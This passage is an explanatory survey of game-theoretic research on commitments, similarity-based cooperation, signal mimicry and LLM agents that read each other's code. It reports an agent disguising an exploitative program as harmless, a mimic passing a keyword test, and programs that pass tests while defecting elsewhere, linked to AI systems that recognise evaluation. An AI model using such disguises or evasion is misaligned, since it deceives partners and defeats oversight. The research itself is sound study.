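Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where populations end up if players learn or imitate instead of reasoning. Their results mostly support Bagwell. Under a wide class of learning rules, including replicator dynamics, populations that start near the no-commitment equilibrium move to it, and the range of starting points for which this holds does not vanish as the error goes to zero. Near the high-commitment equilibrium, replicator dynamics cycle. When nearly all leaders play S,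 followers who ignore the signal do slightly better and multiply. Leaders then gain by playing C, which makes the signal worth reading again.

Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations whose members occasionally try a random strategy. If each population has more than 1/*e* members (100 for a 1% error) and these experiments are rare enough, the populations spend nearly all their time without commitment. Only one of the learning rules led reliably to commitment, and it required players to know exactly how common each strategy was on the other side. They call this assumption somewhat unrealistic, though a platform operator might be able to supply these figures.

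### Why doubt helps

Bagwell's argument depends on the follower having no doubt about the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider this unlikely in practice, because leaders differ in their preferences, beliefs and rationality. A follower with some doubt has a reason to observe the leader's action, which gives the leader a reason to commit.

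In Bagwell's game, B acts on what it sees whenever its prior belief that A will play S lies between *e* and 1 − *e*. Suppose the error *e* is 10%, and that 15% of leaders always play S and another 15% always play C, regardless of payoff. B's belief must then lie between 15% and 85% however the remaining leaders behave, so B always acts on what it sees. The remaining leaders get a payoff of 4.8 from playing S and 4.2 from playing C, so they all commit. Commitment therefore requires no randomising, and the no-commitment equilibrium no longer exists.

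It also matters whether B misreads the commitment or fails to see it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a follower that sees the leader's choice perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. With Bagwell's payoffs, A earns 5 by playing S if an uninformed B expects S. If A switched to C, an informed B would play C and an uninformed B would play S, so A would earn 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*) on average. The commitment therefore holds if *p* is at least one half. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, the minimum is three quarters. With Bagwell's payoffs, a follower that misses the commitment 40% of the time does less damage than one that misreads it one time in a million but is already certain what the leader will do, because an observation can overturn a firm belief only if it cannot be false.

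A follower may also see a commitment accurately but learn from it only roughly what the leader will do. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies a firm that can commit only to a set of quantities and chooses the exact amount later. In one example, the firm would earn 0.40 by committing to an exact quantity and 0.12 with no commitment. If it can commit only to selling either less than 1.5 units or at least 1.5, it earns 0.15. If its choices are "between 1/8 and 1/3" and "any other quantity", it may earn only 0.08. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that when the sets are unbroken ranges that don't overlap, a leader earns at least the lowest payoff it could get without commitment. It can earn less when a set has a gap, as "any other quantity" does.

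### A matching promise that might be fake

Bagwell's reasoning also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A can submit either a program that matches B's action or one that always defects, and B misidentifies the program with probability *e*. If B is certain that A submitted the matching program, B cooperates whatever it observes. A could then submit the defecting program instead and earn 5 rather than 3, so always submitting the matching program is not an equilibrium.

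An equilibrium in which both agents randomise also preserves most of the value. A submits the genuine program with probability (1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*). B always cooperates when the program looks genuine and sometimes cooperates when it looks fake. This equilibrium exists if *e* is at most one third. With a 10% error rate, A's program is genuine 82% of the time, and A earns 2.88 on average and B earns 2.45. With a 1% error rate, the figures are 98%, 2.99 and 2.94.

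Even without this occasional fraud, B has good reason to act on what it sees if it knows that a fifth of all agents always defect and the error is 10%. An agent that can choose then earns 2.8 by submitting the genuine program and 1.4 by faking it, so it keeps its promise every time.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but it is easier to escape than in Bagwell's game, where a leader that plays S against a follower playing C loses 1. An agent that offers to match loses nothing against a defector, because its program defects too.

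### Commitments inferred from a limited record

B often isn't shown A's commitment and has to infer it from A's past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies followers that observe a leader's past actions accurately, but only a limited number of them. Limited observation doesn't harm a commitment to always take the same action, since every observation confirms it, but it can ruin a commitment to randomise.

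With perfect observation, A could earn more than 5 in Bagwell's game by committing to toss a coin between S and C. B would gain equally from either reply. If B broke the tie by playing S, A would earn 5 or 6, an average of 5.5. But if B estimates the probabilities from 100 past actions, there is a 46% chance that fewer than half of them were S. B would then play C, leaving A with an average of 3.5. Across both cases A would average about 4.58, less than the 5 it would earn by always playing S.

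A longer record would not help, because a fair coin gives fewer heads than tails about half the time, however many flips B sees. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the loss never disappears in games where the leader has two actions, its best commitment is random, and a slightly different estimate would lead the follower to a reply that is much worse for the leader. They propose that the leader play S more often than it strictly needs to, which leaves a margin for error.

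| A's chance of playing S | A's payoff if B knows it exactly | With 100 observations | With 10 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.50 | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| 60% | 5.40 | 5.37 | 5.07 |
| 70% | 5.30 | 5.30 | 5.21 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With the right margin, the leader's payoff approaches the ideal as the record grows, although a leader with more options needs a longer record. Muthukumar and Sahai also show that leaders have little to gain from being misunderstood, because the most they can gain over the ideal payoff shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations.

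They tested the margin on random games in which a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker watches before choosing where to strike. Without a margin, the defender did much worse than the ideal on average, even when the attacker had made many observations. With one, the defender's shortfall roughly halved each time the number of observations quadrupled. A platform that inspects its agents at random faces a similar problem. If it inspects just often enough to deter cheating, about half the agents that estimate the rate from experience will think that cheating is worthwhile.

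In the model, the leader follows one fixed strategy and the follower believes this. The model doesn't cover an agent that builds a good record in order to break it later.

### Plans that leak

An agent may also give away its intentions by accident. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass drop the usual assumption that a player can change its plan without affecting what the others do. Their players are translucent, meaning that others might detect a change of plan. A facial expression could reveal such a change in a person, and a draft message or a line in a log might reveal it in an AI agent.

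Suppose A and B both intend to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A considers defecting. With probability *p* its plan leaks, B defects in response, and A earns 1. Otherwise A earns 5. A's expected payoff from defecting is 5 − 4*p*, which is no better than the 3 it gets by cooperating if *p* is at least one half. Each agent only has to believe that the other would probably notice a planned defection, so neither needs to understand the other's code or submit to any enforcement.

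False alarms raise the minimum *p*. If B also suspects a cooperative A with probability *f* and defects, A earns 3(1 − *f*) by cooperating, and *p* must be at least (2 + 3*f*)/4. With *f* at 10%, the minimum rises from 50% to 57.5%. If B is equally likely to make either error, it has to be right at least 5/7 of the time, which is also the accuracy an agent needs if it has committed to matching its partner's action.

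Halpern and Pass show that translucency permits cooperation but does not guarantee it. In their general analysis, players rule out a strategy only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some other strategy. Cooperation survives this test because it can bring 3 while defection can bring 1, but defection survives too. An agent that learned to hide its plans would lower *p*, and cooperation would fail once its partners realised this.

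### Paying to look

Observing a commitment accurately may have a cost. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the economist Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that any observation cost, however small, removes the value of commitment in pure-strategy equilibria. A follower that is already certain what the leader will do won't pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends this result to many standard models of competition between firms, and finds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational.

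Randomising helps here as well. If looking at A's choice in Bagwell's game lowers B's payoff by *c*, there is an equilibrium in which A plays S with probability 1 − *c* and B looks half the time. For a small *c*, A still earns 5.

Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer apply the idea to AI agents in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). In their model, one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. Suppose A can entrust data to B or walk away. If A walks away, both get 1. If A entrusts the data, B can cooperate, which gives both 3, or defect, which gives B 5 and A nothing. Without simulation, B would defect, so A walks away.

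If simulating B reduces A's payoff by *c* = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which A simulates B half the time and otherwise trusts it blindly, while B cooperates 90% of the time. B earns an average of 3 whether it cooperates or defects, since defecting earns it 5 if A trusts it blindly and 1 if A simulates it and walks away. A earns 2.7 on average. In general, B defects with probability *c*, so it is more trustworthy when *c* is lower. A still simulates B half the time when *c* is lower, because B would defect if A simulated it less often. A and B could still be stuck in the equilibrium in which A never trusts B.

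Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation can benefit both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player that might be simulated. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has a further obstacle, which is that the simulating player would defect whatever it learned about the other player.

They also find cases in which simulation leaves both players worse off. Suppose B can stay out of a joint project, which gives both players 1, or join and expose a weak point in one of two places. If B joins and A cooperates, both get 3. If A attacks the right place, A gets 4 and B loses 1. If A attacks the wrong place, A gets 0 and B gets 3. Without simulation, A can only guess where the weak point is, so it does better to cooperate, and B joins. Now suppose A can find the weak point by simulating B, which reduces A's payoff by 0.1. Because B then risks an attack, it joins at most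 10% of the time. B's average payoff falls to 1 and A's to at most 1.2, so A would gain by making it harder for itself to simulate B.

### Cooperating with agents that look similar

Two agents may not need to see each other's plans, code or records if they can tell how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that each receive a single number measuring how much their strategies differ, usually with some random noise. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might know that they came from the same code base.

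The simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent earns 4, instead of the usual 5, by defecting against a cooperator. Each player chooses a threshold for its agent. Each agent then receives a measured difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The agent cooperates if this measured difference is no greater than its own threshold.

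If both thresholds are 1, the agents always cooperate and each earn 3. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so A cooperates 80% of the time and B 90% of the time. A's average payoff falls to 2.90. A can't become less cooperative without also becoming less similar to B, which makes B cooperate less, and A loses more from this than it gains by defecting more often.

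This depends on the temptation to defect. With the usual payoff of 5, the same change would raise A's average to 3.08, so full cooperation would not be an equilibrium. With equal thresholds, the agents could then each cooperate at most two thirds of the time, for a payoff of about 2.56.

The amount of noise matters little in this example. If the random number ranged from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the players could raise their thresholds to 100 and still cooperate every time. The shape of the noise distribution matters more. Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse bell-curve noise in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the agents cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium because the threshold can't lie above the curve's peak.

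Their main theorem shows that, for any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax value, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1 and so gives the players little information. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 when both players submit the agreed strategies and 1 when either does something else, which triggers punishment. This closely resembles the program that cooperates only with its exact copy. Somebody has to design the measure to fit the desired outcome, so the theorem doesn't show that a natural measure of similarity would work.

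A second theorem addresses the problem of too many equilibria, which arises when agents read each other's code. It covers symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest when their strategies are copies, and reveal little when it is high. The best equilibria then give both players the same payoff, because a player doing worse could submit a copy of the other's strategy. The game with a temptation of 4 qualifies, since cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. The theorem doesn't apply with a temptation of 5, because the payoffs don't add up in this way.

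Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate like this. They built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to learn. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. They measured the difference between the two networks as the average distance between their outputs, plus noise. The networks took turns improving their strategies against each other.

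Networks that started from random settings practically never learned to cooperate. Their average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26, slightly worse than mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random opponents. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. The networks settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these 28 runs. The average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs usually differed by only about 0.04.

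The result shows that agents can learn to use a noisy measure of similarity, but only with a head start. Even then, the networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but less once they trained against each other. A random opponent is also easy to tell from a copy. A defector trained to resemble a cooperator would be a harder test, and agents that copy each other's signals could produce such defectors. Finally, the experimenters supplied an honest measurement, whereas agents from rival firms would need to obtain one, perhaps from a mediator or through attestation.

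### Which commitments tolerate error

Simple commitments keep most of their value with error rates of 10%, provided that the other agent keeps reading them, so Bagwell's result doesn't show that commitments are useless unless others can see them perfectly. The matching promise tolerates error rates of up to one third, and a commitment to S in Bagwell's game tolerates up to one quarter. Commitments are fragile when a tiny misreading completely changes the other agent's response, as with programs that require an exact copy and random commitments set exactly where the other agent would change its reply. Designers can protect the random commitments by setting them a margin away from that point, but they can't add a margin to programs that require an exact copy.

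Error does the most harm when an agent is so sure of its partner that it stops checking. Copies of one model may be especially exposed to this because they can predict each other's normal behaviour. If every instance assumes that the rest have kept their commitments, an instance that its owner has altered can defect without anyone acting on the evidence. An operator could reduce the risk by paying for random inspections itself, so that checks do not depend on an agent thinking them worthwhile. The operator should also design its tools to report "unknown" when they are unsure, because agents cope better with sometimes missing a commitment than with sometimes misreading one.

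## What happens when strategies and signals are copied

An agent on a shared platform can use what it sees of another agent in several ways. It may copy the other's whole strategy, so that it treats every partner as the other would. When agents do this, conditional cooperation can spread through a population that started with almost none. An agent may instead copy only the visible signal and go on defecting. Such agents are called mimics, and they can destroy conditional cooperation. An agent may also copy nothing and search the other's strategy for a weakness.

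### Green beards and secret handshakes

Biologists worked on this problem before game theorists did. William Hamilton in 1964 and Richard Dawkins in 1976 imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait, such as a green beard, and makes them help anyone else who has the trait. Such a gene can sustain cooperation between unrelated carriers (*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, 2011).

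An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that two carriers of the green-beard gene don't face a Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoff is the spread of the gene. With the standard payoffs, they earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so each carrier's cooperation raises their total whatever the other does. The thought experiment assumes that only carriers can grow the beard. Biologists still debate to what extent green-beard genes exist in nature.

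In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson introduced a similar idea to game theory, called the secret handshake. Suppose a few newcomers, called signallers, enter a population of defectors. Signallers use a signal that does not reduce their payoff, cooperate with anyone who shows it, and defect on everyone else. They earn 3 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, so if they make up a share *x* of the population, they average 1 + 2*x*. Defectors earn 1 from everyone. Signallers therefore earn more than defectors however few they are, though the lead is small at first. They average 1.02 at 1% of the population and 2 at 50%. Agents that copy the best earners will copy the signallers' whole strategy, and cooperation will spread.

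Once everyone is a signaller, plain defectors can't spread again. A plain defector doesn't give the signal, so everyone defects on it, and it earns 1 while the others earn 3. But Robson saw that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the signallers' success is temporary, because a later newcomer can give the signal and then defect.

Later models replaced the beard with a "tag", which can be any visible mark. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) describes an early computer model that placed tags on a continuous scale and let agents' tolerance for different tags evolve. In the paper's own model, selection can favour cooperation even if agents do not live near others of their kind. In 2018, Paul Smaldino, Thomas Flamson and Richard McElreath studied covert signals, which the intended audience recognises and others overlook. Covert signals are harder to copy because a mimic has to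 notice them first, but this protection is weak where agents can search one another's message logs.

### How mimics invade

Biologists describe mimicry as involving three parties. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) calls them the model, the mimic that takes on the model's appearance, and the perceiver that the mimic fools. Some spiders, for example, lure male moths by imitating the pheromones of female moths. These spiders took many generations to evolve that scent, but a software agent can copy a greeting or a block of code in one step.

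Suppose everyone is a signaller and one mimic arrives. If nobody can tell it from a signaller, it earns 5 in every meeting, while the signallers earn 3 from each other. Now suppose a signaller detects a mimic with probability *p* and defects when it does. The mimic then earns 1 when its partner detects it and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*p*. This is more than 3 whenever *p* is below one half, so the signallers must detect mimics more than half the time to keep them out.

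That threshold applies to a single mimic. A large group of mimics can earn more than signallers that would have kept out a few, because each signaller then loses more often to mimics it fails to detect. If mimics make up a share *m* of the population, signallers average 3(1 − *m*) + *pm* and mimics average (5 − 4*p*)(1 − *m*) + *m*. Mimics earn more once *m* exceeds (4*p* − 2)/(3*p* − 1).

| Chance of detecting a mimic | A lone mimic earns | Mimics earn more than signallers if their share is above |
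| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4.0 | 0% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0% |
| 55% | 2.8 | 31% |
| 60% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 80% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 94% |

The last column matters more for AI agents than for animals, because one owner can start many copies at once. An attacker facing 1,000 signallers that detect 60% of mimics would need just over 1,000 mimics to give other agents a reason to copy the mimics. If the signallers detected 75%, the attacker would need 4,000.

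Replicator dynamics show how fast this happens. In this model, a strategy with share *x* that earns *u* grows at the rate *x*(*u* − *ū*), where *ū* is the average payoff in the population. If 10% of agents are undetectable mimics, signallers earn 2.7, mimics earn 4.6 and the average is 2.89. The mimics' share then grows at 0.1 × 1.71, or about 17 percentage points per unit of time. The growth ends when all agents show the signal, defect and earn 1. The signal is then uninformative, and a new secret handshake can spread.

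### Cooperators that stop checking

Signallers can also lose their protection without any mimics. Suppose some agents show the signal but cooperate with everyone. While no defectors are present, these unconditional cooperators earn 3, the same as signallers, so their share can drift upwards by chance. If checking a partner's signal takes time or money, they earn slightly more than signallers, and their share will grow without relying on chance.

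A plain defector earns 5 from an unconditional cooperator and 1 from a signaller. If unconditional cooperators make up a share *u* of the population, the defector earns 1 + 4*u* on average, which is more than 3 when *u* exceeds one half. Defectors can then invade even though no one has forged the signal.

What follows depends on how many signallers are left. Unconditional cooperators suffer most from the defectors, because they earn 0 from them while signallers earn 1. As they disappear, the defectors run out of victims, and eventually the signallers earn more than the defectors again. With shares *s* for signallers and *d* for defectors, the replicator equations keep the quantity (*d* + 2*u*)/*s* − 2 ln(*u*/*s*) constant, which makes it possible to calculate the whole episode. Starting with hardly any defectors, it runs like this:

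| Unconditional cooperators at the start | Defectors at their peak | Unconditional cooperators afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 9% | 38% |
| 80% | 65% | 7% |
| 90% | 89% | 0.1% |

The longer a population goes without a defector, the worse the outbreak of defection can be when one arrives. The population recovers in this model because some signallers always survive. In a small population, the signallers might all have vanished before the defector arrived, and then defectors would take over completely. An operator can guard against this by adding a few harmless test defectors, which give signallers a small, steady advantage over agents that don't check.

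### Defences that survive copying

A defence against mimics has to rely on something an agent can't acquire by copying what it sees. **Changing the signal** is the simplest option. Suppose a group adopts a new signal at regular intervals, and mimics take a fraction *x* of each interval to learn it. A mimic then earns 1 during that fraction and 5 for the rest, an average of 5 − 4*x*. This is the same formula as for detection, so the defence works only if mimics take more than half of each interval to learn the signal. Weekly changes therefore protect a group against mimics that take four days to learn the signal, but not against those that take two. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* similarly notes that recognition by tags depends on mutation, or something else, keeping the tags diverse. The group's own members also have to learn each new signal, through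 a channel that mimics can't read.

A private key keeps mimics out of a group as long as nobody steals it, because a mimic that copies a member's signed messages still can't sign new ones. But a member with a genuine key can still defect, and the group has to withdraw that member's key to exclude it.

A signal that is harder for opportunists to send than for honest agents separates the two only while that difference lasts. An audit of past dealings can deter opportunists if each of them has to forge its records from scratch, but once one has produced a convincing forgery, the others can copy it with little effort. Opportunists can also post a deposit as easily as anyone, but a deposit holds up better against copying because they still lose the money if someone observes them defecting.

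**Conditioning on behaviour** means judging a partner by what it does. Suppose signallers use grim trigger, which means they never cooperate again with a partner that has defected on them. After each round, there is a probability *w* of another. A mimic that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, which averages 5 − 4*w* per round. If another round is more than 50% likely, the mimic does worse than a cooperator. A mimic can still cooperate until the stakes rise and then defect, but its partner gets the full benefit of cooperation until then.

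Deposits and judgement by behaviour make it hard for an agent to copy the signal without also copying the conduct. Remote attestation could do the same for program equilibrium, because an agent could no longer show a cooperative program without running one.

### When defectors look exactly like cooperators

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about the case in which all such defences fail. They consider two players, A and B, whose programs get only partial information about each other. For instance, an agent may know only that its partner belongs to the same family of models. Suppose that for every program A might submit, and whatever that program might observe, there is another program that looks the same to B and takes whichever action A prefers. B's response then can't depend on what A does. If this is true of both players, equilibria without randomising can produce only the outcomes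 that such equilibria produce in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

The condition is demanding because, with two possible actions, every group of programs that look alike to B must contain at least one that cooperates and one that defects. If B can sort ten programs into six groups, at least one group has only one member, so the theorem no longer applies. Cooperation is then possible, though not guaranteed. Partial information about A can be enough for B if it is tied to A's conduct.

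Tests are a weak source of such information. If B knows only how A's program behaved on test cases, A can submit a program that passes them all and defects in every other situation. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to AI systems that can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

They also adapt DUPOC, the program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, to partial information. The new version receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, each with a probability. It cooperates if the programs that would provably cooperate with it have a combined probability above a set level. Suppose the level is 80% and 90% of the agents with a certain signal are genuine. The new version cooperates with all of them, and the remaining 10% earn 5. Partial information therefore makes DUPOC possible to exploit, which the original was not.

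In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could support and how much replicator dynamics selected. This agrees with the simple calculation for mimics, in which the result depends entirely on how often they are detected.

### Language models that read and rewrite programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can read strategies and how the models use what they read. They first took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked a model to predict whether each program would cooperate in every one of ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They ran every program to find the right answer.

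OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 12 models, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced revealing class names. It still scored 84.2% when they also replaced all other names with meaningless strings, so it relied mostly on the program's logic rather than its names. Models without built-in reasoning did much better when they worked through the code step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original programs. All the models did worse at judging programs that make random choices.

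An accuracy of 88% is well above the 50% needed to keep out a rare mimic, and newer models probably read code better. But people had written these programs to play the game, not to mislead a reader. A mimic could try new versions of its program until a model misjudged it, so its chance of escaping detection would be much higher than 12%. The test also covered only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator. A signaller needs to know how its partner will treat it, which is harder to predict when each program's behaviour depends on the other.

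Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let agents respond to each other's code. Two agents, both running on the model Kimi-K2, played ten stages. At each stage, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the history of play, described a new strategy in words and turned it into a program. The two programs then played each other and could read each other's current code as they did so. The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions:

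- *Payoff maximisers* simply had to maximise their own score.
- *Cooperative agents* had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves.
- *Deceptive agents* could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the standard payoffs, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players, each with their own colour, move around a small grid. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

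GPT-4o classified how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. After the first stage, it found no clear reaction to the opponent in only 9.9% of cases, which suggests that the agents were reading and using each other's strategies. They seldom copied them directly, and those that did were mainly cooperative agents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' programs. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness, and only they used feints at all regularly. Payoff maximisers did some defending and some exploiting. One language model's judgement of another's intentions is imprecise, but these differences fit the agents' instructions.

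One agent copied parts of its opponent's code to disguise an attempt to exploit that opponent. In the ninth stage of a Coin Game, it worked out that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it asked for a program that reused the opponent's helper functions, so that the code would look "harmless and familiar". It also wanted a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The finished program made the predictions and reused two of the opponent's functions but left out the decoy and the comment.

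Cooperative agents had moderate losses against the other two types, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler with each stage as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The programs also read less of each other's code during play and relied more on the opponent's past moves. The agents adopted this defence of conditioning on behaviour by themselves, though they may just have reproduced tit for tat from the models' training data, where it is very common.

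### Which types take over

To find out which type would win in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured each type's average payoff against every other type and put the results into the replicator equation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could keep out a few newcomers, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers displaced both cooperative and deceptive agents from every starting mixture. The researchers suggest that tit for tat helped cooperative agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is effective and easy to write. A comparable strategy for the Coin Game has to track positions on the grid as well as past conduct.

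These results show that neither deception nor cooperation always wins when agents can read each other's code. They come from one model, two games and ten runs per pairing. The replicator equation also modelled the copying of instructions rather than programs, so an agent that switched type wrote a new program. The agents always saw the real code, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge may overstate what agents could see outside an experiment. A mimic that could show one program and run another would probably have done better than their deceptive agents.

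A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how easily such a mimic might succeed. Pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 had to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without coordinating beforehand. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is much more robust than Tennenholtz's program, which would have defected at any difference in the text of the code. But one test the researchers suggested to the agents was to count how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. A mimic could pass that test by adding "cooperate" to its code a few dozen times, though the experiment included no mimics.

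Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied populations whose members can't read each other's code. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with each style of prompt. Twelve agents, each with one of these three attitudes, then played 1,000 rounds against every other agent. After each tournament, one agent copied another's attitude, with higher earners more likely to be copied. This continued until all twelve had the same attitude. Agents drew a new strategy for each match, so again the attitude spread rather than a particular program.

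*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. The ranges cover the models and prompt styles. In the rows with errors, each intended action had a 10% chance of being replaced by its opposite.

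| Starting population | Expected by chance | Willis and colleagues' two models | Zúñiga Bolívar's four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third aggressive, no errors | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| One third aggressive, with errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no errors | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, with errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggression spread less often than chance would predict in every case, because aggressive strategies scored poorly against cooperative ones. With the basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies averaged 1.42 points per round against its cooperative ones, while the cooperative ones averaged 2.99 against each other. The cooperative strategies mostly began by cooperating and then copied the opponent's moves, so an aggressor gained little before they retaliated. Neutral strategies behaved in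 much the same way, and the two groups supported each other.

Errors weakened this protection in nearly every case. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make deliberate aggression harder to identify, since an agent that suffers a defection can no longer be sure that its partner meant it. Having models criticise and rewrite their own strategies also narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies for all four of Zúñiga Bolívar's models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies went from earning 61% of the cooperative strategies' average payoff to 91%. Cooperation may therefore have succeeded in these experiments partly because the models had little practice at writing good aggressive strategies.

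The outlook is worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others and tended to copy the model and instruction of those who earned more. They could not see or copy the strategy that the model had written. The agents played three games, each for 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64:

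- In the *public goods game*, agents could contribute to a fund that doubles and is then shared equally.
- In the *collective risk game*, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes.
- In the *common resource game*, a stock such as a forest collapses if agents take too much of it.

The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of imitation. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

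| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results are in tension with his own and leaves open whether population size or the copying method explains the difference. The size of the group in which agents play explains at least a large part of it, because the 2026 simulation used the same copying rule for groups of 4 and groups of 64. Results for GPT-5.4 Mini, which both studies used, suggest that the choice of model matters less than the game. The model produced the most cooperative result in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, where cooperative agents took over in 70% of runs with one prompt. In groups of 64, its selfish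 version took over most of the population in two of the three games.

Cooperation is hard in large groups for two reasons. First, an agent that contributes 1 point to the public fund gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Second, agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not which ones. An agent in a pair can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a group of 64 that hurts everyone. Conditioning on behaviour, the best defence in pairs, needs a way to single out the offender. Willis and colleagues think public-spirited agents survived in small groups partly because some of those groups happened to contain no selfish members and earned far more than the rest.

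Imitation tends to amplify whatever behaviour the rules reward. In *CoopEval*, imitation raised cooperation almost to the maximum when agents interacted repeatedly or had mediators or contracts, and nearly eliminated cooperation when they had none of these. In bargaining, imitation spreads hard demands until clashes make them unprofitable. The simulation of 512 users included no reputations, contracts or communication, and Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need mechanisms like these.

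### Copies of the same model

Two copies of one model might have further reasons to cooperate. If they work for the same owner, they may share a goal. The calculation for the green-beard gene then applies, because cooperation always raises their joint payoff and they face no dilemma. Copies that work for rival firms don't have this reason.

Another possible reason to cooperate is that identical agents tend to make identical choices. Suppose A believes that B, its copy, will choose as A does with probability *m*. A's average payoffs are then the same as when a partner has promised to match A's action but may misread it, so on this reasoning A should cooperate if *m* is above 5/7. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended a version of this argument in the 1980s and called it superrationality. Critics reply that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A earns more by defecting whatever B is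 going to do. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, and an AI agent might reason either way.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Copies with different prompts, documents or owners may choose differently, and so may copies with the same prompt if they sample their answers at random. A also has to know that B is a copy rather than a mimic.

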